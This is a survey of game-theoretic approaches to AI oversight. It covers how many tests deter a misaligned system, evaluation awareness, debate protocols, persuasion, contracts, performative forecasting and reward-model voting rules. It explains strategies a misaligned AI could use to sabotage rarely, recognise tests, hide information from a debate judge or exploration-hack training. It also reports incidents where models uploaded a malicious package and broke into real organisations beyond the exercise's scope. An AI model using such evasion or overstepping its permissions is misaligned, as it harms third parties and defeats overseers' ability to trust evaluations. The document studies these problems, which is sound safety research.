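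A halfer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) makes the opposite mistake and doesn't count the extra waking at all. If the heads bet paid $3, tails would be the better plan, but she would compare 1/2 × $3 with 1/2 × $2 and bet on heads. A CDT thirder and an EDT halfer each count the extra waking once, and both choose correctly in both games. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) cites proofs that these two combinations are always compatible with the best advance plan. The proof for halfers depends on which version of halving they use, and Conitzer describes a more complicated game in which an EDT halfer chooses a worse plan.

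### How many tests deter bad behaviour?

Suppose a misaligned AI system gets 1 from doing a real task properly, R from sabotaging it, and 0 if the developer never deploys it. The developer runs N tests that look exactly like the real task and deploys the system only if it behaves well in all of them. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

gᴺ × [g + (1 − g)R].

Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that if sabotage is worth R times as much as honest work, always behaving well is the best policy when the number of tests, N, is at least R − 1. If R is ten, nine tests are enough.

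A CDT thirder reaches the same answer by reasoning about the task in front of it. If it always behaves well elsewhere, the chance that this task is real is 1/(N + 1), so sabotage earns R/(N + 1) on average and good behaviour earns 1. Adding more real tasks doesn't change the threshold, because it makes the present task more likely to be real but also increases what the system loses if it fails a test.

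Other ways of reasoning give different numbers:

- An EDT halfer compares whole policies by their original value, so it also needs R − 1 tests.
- An EDT agent that cannot choose at random needs only one test, because sabotaging anywhere means sabotaging the test too.
- An EDT thirder needs 2(R − 1) tests, or 18 in the example. With ten tests, behaving well 90% of the time is really worth 0.66, but this agent values it at 1.06, more than the 1 it gets from always behaving well. Runs that reach deployment contain more situations than runs that end in an early failure, so it gives them too much weight.

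Chen and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to choose how an AI agent forms beliefs and evaluates choices, and could even give it an inconsistent combination such as the EDT thirder's. In this model, an agent with that combination would misbehave more, so the developer would catch it more often, but it would do more damage if it passed testing undetected.

### When the system can't be fully deterred

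In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. It faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, passing every test would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it plans ahead and gets nothing from honest work, its best policy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing every test and, if it passes, about ten successful sabotages in real use.

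By Bayes' rule, an assistant that passes still has a 27% chance of being misaligned. Running more tests barely changes this, because a misaligned assistant responds by misbehaving less often, which keeps its chance of passing near 37%. More tests do reduce the sabotage. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would average about one case.

An AI system that dislikes honest work is easier to catch. In Chen and colleagues' main model, it loses 1 unit of utility by doing the real task properly, so it won't behave well often enough to pass a long series of tests. If it gains 9 from sabotage, its chance of passing is 13% with ten tests and 0.2% with fifty.

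These results require the AI system not to know how many tests it has taken. If it remembers them all, the developer can still keep it uncertain about whether the next task is a test by choosing the number of tests at random. But the developer must then deploy it after that many tests, even when a misaligned system would be certain to sabotage the next task. A developer who worries about misalignment won't do that. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding commitment, testing a system with perfect recall doesn't benefit the developer. Giving AI agents a lasting memory therefore makes testing them less useful. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) also describes a game in which giving one player perfect recall hurts both players.

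### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which a player can simulate another before choosing. Suppose a developer gains 10 if an AI system does a job properly and loses 10 if the system sabotages it. The system gets 1 for doing the job properly and 5 for sabotage. The developer can give up 1 to run a simulation that shows exactly what the system will do.

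If the developer always ran the simulation, the system would always behave, but then the developer would be tempted to skip the simulation to save money. If the developer never ran it, the system would always sabotage the job. In one equilibrium, the developer skips the simulation 20% of the time and the system sabotages the job 10% of the time. The developer's average payoff is then 8, whereas a developer who could commit to simulating every time would get 9. Halving the cost of simulation halves the rate of sabotage.

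### Clues that give the game away

Tests rarely copy real work perfectly. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a case where each situation either shows the agent for certain whether it is a test or gives it no information. Clues that expose tests have very different effects from clues that expose real use.

If a system can recognise many tests but never real use, a situation without clues is probably real. A misaligned system will misbehave there, so the tests it fails to recognise will expose it. If the system can often recognise real use, a situation without clues is probably a test. The system can then behave perfectly until it sees proof that it has been deployed, and no number of tests will expose it. In Chen and colleagues' version, where the payoff is 9 for sabotage and −1 for honest work, this happens once the system can recognise more than 10% of real tasks as real.

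Clues that a situation is or isn't a test do less harm to testing when they are unreliable. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose an AI system that dislikes honest work, as long as every clue it might see in deployment also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test.

### How often do models recognise tests?

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the best classifier for each model identified which was the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*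 that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Recognising a test matters less if it doesn't change behaviour. Anthropic looked for cases where a model internally treated a situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

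Two experiments in November 2026 came closer to measuring the effect:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one moving its success rate in opposite directions.

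The second result is not what we would expect from a system that behaves well only when watched. Some models seem to fail because they misunderstand what the tester wants. Fable 5.2's behaviour is closer to the problem described in the theory, but neither experiment measured how often a model can be sure that it is *not* in a test, which matters most in Kovařík and colleagues' theoretical model.

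### Mistaking the real thing for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

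In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet", then decided one step later that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said this in about 1% of its steps during the incident.

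Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. The researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged that possibility 88% of the time, up from 11%, but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its original route to the upload only when told outright that the host was on the public internet.

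A mistaken belief that the company wasn't real can't fully explain why Mythos 5 went ahead. Suppose finishing an exercise has a value of 1 and attacking a real company has a value of −100. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the company is real is below 1%. When asked, Mythos 5 once put that chance at 5%. When challenged about going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and continued.

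Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. In replays, evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate of contact with the company's site from 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. This makes the results hard to interpret, because the same action could come from a model that would attack real companies or from one that is good at spotting simulations.

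### What is still open

The theory needs to cover AI systems that developers retrain after a failed test. Chen and colleagues point out that a misaligned system may have less reason to behave well if it expects a successor with similar goals to get another chance. UK AISI asks how debate between AI systems changes when a debater knows that its answers may lead to retraining. Existing work on designing what players know at each stage of a game mostly assumes perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have observed and done, so Kovařík and colleagues suggest extending it to forgetful players. They also ask whether more capable AI will improve developers' ability to make realistic tests faster than it improves models' ability to recognize them.

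Testing also fails when the tester can't recognise sabotage. A system that can do harm while appearing to behave well will pass any number of tests, so the counts above apply only to tasks that people can both simulate and grade reliably.

Answers would change where evaluators spend their effort. If clues to real use cause the most harm, evaluators should find features that appear only in deployment, such as current news or long histories with a particular user, and include them in some tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how recognisable a test is, and the same approach could measure how recognisable real use is. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests from training data, which would make tests harder to recognise but wouldn't hide signs of deployment.

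The incidents are also a reason for developers to be careful about telling a model that nothing in a test is real. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. A model that did so would be safer when a sandbox fails, and its test results would be better evidence of how it behaves in deployment. But it might also refuse harmless exercises that evaluators need it to attempt, unless they state exactly which systems it may attack.

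## Can incentives make a better-informed AI tell the truth?

A person who asks an AI system for advice often can't check the answer, and the system may gain by misleading them. Economists model this as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who has to act on what the sender says. Unlike a principal who delegates, the receiver keeps the decision and needs only the information. The receiver's problem is to find rules under which honesty is the sender's best strategy.

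### Cheap talk

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied "cheap talk", in which sending a message doesn't itself affect either side's payoff and the receiver can't verify what it says. Suppose an AI system knows how many hours of computing time a job needs, while its user knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The user wants to grant exactly what the job needs, and the system wants ten hours more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours granted and the hours it wants.

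If the user believed exact reports, the system would add ten hours to each. The user would learn to subtract ten, the system would then add twenty, and so on, so the user can't believe any exact report. The user can believe a vaguer report, in which the system says "small" if the job needs less than 30 hours and "large" if it needs more, and the user grants 15 or 65 hours. For a job of exactly 30 hours, the system would like 40, which is 25 away from both grants, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the smaller grant for shorter jobs and the larger grant for longer ones, so it has no reason to lie. If the system wanted 25 or more extra hours, the user could learn nothing from its messages.

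### Persuading without lying

A sender that can commit to a way of gathering evidence has more power. In the main example of Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The best choice for the prosecutor is an investigation that always identifies the guilty but also implicates three innocent people in seven. Out of 100 defendants:

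| | Result says "guilty" | Result says "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 30 | 0 |
| **Innocent** | 30 | 40 |

After a "guilty" result, the chance of guilt is 50%, just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty. Nobody has lied, and the judge has made no mistake in reasoning. But the judge is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation.

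An AI system that chooses which tests to run on its own code is in the prosecutor's position. It could report every result truthfully and still get bad code approved. Kamenica (2019) points out that the sender's power to commit distinguishes this model from other models of communication. But the outcome is the same without an unusual kind of promise if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which of the verifiable results to reveal.

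The judge does much better by committing in advance to a stricter standard. If the judge would convict only when at least 90% sure, the prosecutor's best investigation would implicate about 3 of every 70 innocent defendants, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time. But the judge would then have to acquit any defendant who was probably guilty but whose guilt was less than 90% certain. UK AISI asks whether other rules, such as limits on the form a message can take, would also make a manipulative sender reveal more.

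### Changing what the sender wants

A developer can also retrain the sender. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats rewards as an addition to the system's existing preferences. The designer gives up nothing by providing these rewards and can make them as large as necessary.

Suppose the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, which only the AI system can see, and the system prefers an action that is too high by b. Its payoff from action a is −(a − θ − b)². If the developer imposes a penalty of 2ba, the system's best action becomes θ. The developer can set this penalty without knowing θ, as long as it knows the size of the bias, b.

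The developer may not know how biased the stronger system is, and may rely on a weaker AI monitor that can detect the bias, for example by reading the stronger system's reasoning. The monitor may be biased too. Suppose its bias is 0.1, and the stronger system has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and otherwise none. By Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, if p is below about 9%, the developer should let the monitor only approve the stronger system or replace it with a fixed default action. If p is above about 12%, the developer should let the monitor set the rewards. In between, the developer should let the monitor limit which actions are permitted.

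A menu of reward schedules can also make a biased monitor report truthfully. Each schedule cancels one possible bias, but gives a system with any other bias an incentive to take an extreme action that is very bad for the monitor. The developer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. However, an honest mistake can also trigger the extreme action. If the monitor underestimates the bias by 0.02, the stronger system takes that action 2% of the time, so the scheme is unsuitable where extreme actions are dangerous.

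The model also covers systems that hide their abilities. A capable system can fail a test on purpose, but an incapable one can't fake a pass. If more capable systems tend to be less biased, the developer can offer wider permissions to systems that show what they can do, and she does as well as if she knew everything about them. If more capable systems tend to be more biased, asking them to reveal their abilities is useless, and the best policy is to give every system the same permissions. The model has only one round, so it doesn't cover systems that hide their aims now to avoid retraining later.

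### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. In its recursive form, it works as follows:

1. Debater A answers a question, and debater B disputes the answer.
2. A breaks the argument for its answer into smaller claims.
3. B picks a claim that it says is false, and A breaks that claim down in turn.
4. When a claim is small enough for a person to check, the person checks it. One debater wins and the other loses by the same amount.

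*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. B says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. A traces the function step by step, and B disputes a single step, which calls an outside library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

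The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose A claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes". A states what is in the computer's memory halfway through, and B says which half contains the error. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time.

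The judge has to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of about a million logic gates. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and debater B points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three give its two inputs and its output. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

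A single AI system could also try to prove its answer to a sceptical judge. This works for computations with an exact mathematical definition, but alignment questions usually depend on human judgements, which nobody can write down as a program. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the conclusion depends on every one of many judgements being right, the judge has to check them all. They show that one system is enough if the conclusion would still hold when a small share of the judgements are wrong. If that share is 1%, the judge needs on the order of a hundred checks, multiplied by some technical factors. They recommend using a single system because debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and one of them is truthful.

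### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims that are too hard for anyone to check. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows debaters A and B that x is not prime, but neither can factor it. A dishonestly claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. B knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so B has to guess, and A wins if the guess is wrong.

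If a debate has five rounds with ten ranges in each, a random guesser finds the flaw once in 100,000 debates, so training would nearly always reward the lie.

#### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring A to write out the whole argument in enough detail that a very patient person could check every step. B points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that an honest debater wins with roughly the computing power that the task itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

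One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. A leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If B objects, raters look at that study alone, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- A complete argument that people could check exists, and the debaters can produce it.
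- The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
- Small shifts in those judgements have a limited effect on the conclusion. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for some modest number K.
- The judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other.

The number of human judgements is constant but large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis would probably reduce this a great deal. The first assumption is harder to relax, because an AI system may reach a correct answer in a way that no person could follow, even with unlimited time.

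#### Asking for probabilities

Prover–estimator debate keeps the short, recursive form but changes B's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She is rewarded according to how far off Bob was, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. Later rounds compare Bob's new estimates with his old ones, and the last round compares his estimates with human judgement.

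Bob gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true when ten ranges all look equally likely to contain the smaller factor. In a simplified version with one round, suppose Alice says that 90% is too low for a particular range. She gains 0.1 if she is right, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if she is wrong. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from both sides no longer helps her.

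The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every smaller claim, and has a stable argument, she can expect a positive payoff against any Bob. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power than hers who keeps her average payoff low unless her answers are usually right. The second part holds even if her argument is unstable.

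An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies do. That conclusion would change only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if each study has a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4ε chance of changing, so the argument's stability parameter ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100.

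Alice loses if she can find only unstable arguments, even when her answer is right. Rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but this requirement could rule out much of mathematics and engineering, where one error can ruin the whole result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in a proof checker such as Lean and debate only the rest.

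The method has two limitations. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five rounds, so the training signal for honesty weakens quickly as rounds are added. Each additional claim per round multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof, which defined stability incorrectly.

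#### From equilibrium to training

These theorems show which strategies the game rewards, but a developer needs to know more than that before trusting a system. UK AISI lists four claims to establish: that training taught the systems to play well, that good play means correct answers, that behaviour stays similar after deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. The first claim could fail if a system deliberately avoids trying the moves that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. The fourth is also doubtful, because a system that is right 99.9% of the time might be able to choose when to be wrong.

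A debater can also manipulate the judge while giving correct answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wants both to win and to tell the judge something outside the question. In the 2023 protocol, the judge accepts any probability close enough to the true one. The debater can nudge each estimate up or down within that margin, and over many rounds the hidden information can add up without the debater losing. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that run consistently in one direction, which limits this strategy but not all others. Also, the debaters' opposed payoffs prevent collusion only if neither wants anything besides winning.

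### What happens in experiments

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether debate gives a better training signal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge alone set the reward, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then had the same model also play a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

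The improvement in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. That matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. In early runs of debate, however, the critic won nearly every time by writing at great length, which the judge favoured, so the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge, without any training. A critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts on coding and logic problems in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.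 Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

Human judges benefited from debate more consistently in one recent study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people, over five experiments, to choose between two statements about little-known technologies. About half started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Questioning a single AI adviser left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Groups using weighted votes reached 65.3%. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

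People are also open to rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an emphasis on first impressions. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may have a smaller effect. In training, both sides would learn the tricks, and the effects might cancel out. The researchers didn't test this, because only one side used the tricks.

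*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which two AI advisers work together to narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. However, it lacks the opposed incentives that the debate theorems depend on, so a good result with today's models is weaker evidence about how it would work with advisers that try to mislead the judge.

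### Paying an agent whose options you don't know

Contracts can also give an agent good incentives. Carroll's linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the output, protects a principal who doesn't know all the agent's options. Suppose she knows of one action, which produces 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort, and she offers half the output. The agent can earn 50 − 25 = 25 from the known action, so it will choose an unknown one only if that pays at least as well. Since its only income is half the output, the unknown action must produce at least 50 on average, and she keeps at least 25.

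If the agent's share is α, the principal is guaranteed (1 − α)(100 − 25/α), which is highest at α = ½. Carroll proved that no other contract guarantees more. A linear contract works because the agent can only raise its own pay by raising the principal's payoff too.

The proof assumes that output is never negative. Suppose an unknown action costs the agent nothing and has a 60% chance of producing 200 and a 40% chance of losing 10,000. If the agent is paid half the output and its pay can't fall below zero, it expects 0.6 × 100 = 60 and takes the gamble, but the principal expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10,000 = −3,940.

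A developer could give an AI system a negative reward so that it shared the loss. That wouldn't help if the system valued the harmful outcome more than any reward, or if the harm left the developer unable to retrain it. So UK AISI's question about the best contract when sabotage is possible involves a tradeoff between reducing the probability of harm and keeping the system useful. Answering it also requires assuming some limit on what the system can do. If the possible harm is unlimited and the system might gain from it, every contract has an unlimited worst case, and the only safe choice is not to use the system. Restricting the system's permissions could justify the assumption, but someone would have to show that the restrictions hold.

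No contract can list every situation. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in some cases, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have argued that a reward function is incomplete in the same way. When people's contracts have gaps, courts and shared customs help to fill them. For example, an employee told to move boxes quickly knows not to knock over a colleague. An AI system needs some substitute for these courts and customs, and the theory of incomplete contracts doesn't yet include a way to build one.

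### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose an AI system only makes forecasts and is rewarded for accuracy. The usual way to set the reward is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting the probability it actually believes. With squared error, for example, a forecaster that reports probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. But this works only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, and forecasts that do are called performative.

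Say the event is the failure of a bank. If the published forecast is p, worried customers make the real chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The forecaster's average loss is:

| Forecast | Real chance of failure | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10% | 0.10 |
| **50%** | 50% | 0.25 |
| **100%** | 90% | 0.10 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that the bank is certain to survive or certain to fail. Both statements are false, but making either one makes the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer survival, so it might bring down the bank.

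UK AISI points to two proposals for avoiding this. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested scoring the system only on random occasions when nobody reads its forecast, so that it has no incentive to steer events. If the chance of failure is 10% when nobody sees a forecast, the system forecasts 10%. But the chance rises to 18% once people read that forecast, so it is accurate only for a world in which nobody reads it.

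Rubi Hudson's 2024 proposal makes forecasters compete by rewarding each one according to how much better it did than the others. Hudson designed it for forecasts that help someone choose between actions, but it also works in the bank example. Suppose customers react to the average of two forecasters' predictions. If both predict 0%, one can gain by predicting 10% instead, because the real chance is then 14% and its forecast is closer. The same incentive keeps moving them towards 50%, where neither gains by changing its forecast. Making the event more predictable improves both forecasters' scores equally, so neither earns a greater reward by doing so.

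People may not want the honest forecast. In this example, it makes the bank five times as likely to fail as a false assurance of safety does. A scoring rule can reward accuracy, but someone still has to decide whether accuracy should be the goal when the forecast itself causes harm.

A similar conflict arises when what a system may do depends on the confidence it reports. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies a designer who has only a scoring rule and a threshold for approval. Suppose a system may act alone if it reports at least 90% confidence, but it is only 80% confident. Under the squared-error rule, reporting 90% raises its expected penalty by only 0.1² = 0.01. It will exaggerate if it values acting alone at more than 0.01.

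### What overseers still need to know

For debate, the main theoretical question is whether stability is necessary. In some fields, mathematicians have shown how to turn a fragile computation into one that tolerates errors, and UK AISI asks whether something similar is possible for arguments in ordinary language. It also wants protocols that tolerate systematic human error. One idea is to assume that people are wrong about a small, unknown share of questions, and to have the protocol report uncertainty whenever mistakes on those questions could reverse the answer. A system can also be honest but mistaken, so defining honesty separately from correctness might allow weaker assumptions.

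Research on persuasion and rewards lacks a theory that covers many rounds, in which the developer changes the rules after seeing what the system does and the system expects this. Research on contracts lacks a guarantee that accounts for the possibility of catastrophic actions without making the agent useless. For forecasts, UK AISI asks the more basic question of what a developer should reward when the forecast changes the result.

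If these problems were solved, a developer could choose how to handle each question she puts to a more capable system. She could rely on a debate where the argument is stable and people's errors are limited, ask for a formal proof where one is possible, and withhold permissions where neither method applies. She can't yet use the theory to make these choices for real systems, so she has to test each method on questions whose answers she already knows and hope that it works as well on the others.

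## Whose preferences should an AI follow when people disagree?

To reward an AI system for good answers, someone must first decide which answers are good, and people often disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit one scoring network, the reward model, to comparisons made by many raters. Fitting the model combines the raters' preferences into one ranking, so it is a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about every method of learning from preferences.

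Developers rarely choose the rule for combining people's preferences deliberately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual approach treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. That is reasonable when raters are judging whether a summary is accurate, but not when they want different things.

### A cycle that no score can represent

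Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. Answer A encourages it, B lists the arguments on both sides, and C advises against it. Ann ranks the answers A-B-C, Ben ranks them B-C-A, and Cara, who dislikes neutral answers, ranks them C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores can match it. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although each vote was two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that large sets of preferences almost always contain a cycle, though raters who mostly agree would produce few cycles.

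### Reward modelling is a Borda count

In a Borda count, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward modelling ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ in ways the model can't see. An answer's rank then depends on its average win rate against the other answers.

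The usual reward model, called Bradley–Terry, predicts that an answer with score r beats one with score s with probability 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates.

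Suppose 100 people rate the three answers about the job. If 34 of them agree with Ann, 33 with Ben and 33 with Cara, A wins 50.5% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 49.5%. A policy trained only to get the highest score will always give answer A, although 66 people prefer C to A. If one person moves from Ann's group to Ben's, the policy will always give B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions, where 80% of the customers are high-income students. Raters compare an answer about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, with other advice, such as essay tips. Suppose the answers have these values to the students:

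| | Explains the grant | Gives essay tips |
|---|---|---|
| **High-income students (80%)** | 5 | 6 |
| **Low-income students (20%)** | 10 | 0 |
| **Average value** | 6 | 4.8 |
| **Share who prefer it** | 20% | 80% |

The reward model scores the essay tips higher, although the grant answer is worth more on average. If missing out on the grant were ten times as bad for low-income students, everyone would still make the same choices and the reward model would be the same, so it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority objects. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this isn't always a fault, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

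Scores also depend on which answers are in the sample. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. The developers then add a clumsy paraphrase of B that everybody likes less than B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against the paraphrase, an average of 70%, so B now gets the highest score. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

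A small step in preparing the data can change which voting rule the reward model follows. Developers often replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting rule has every property we might want. The theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It considers three conditions:

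- If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all three. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

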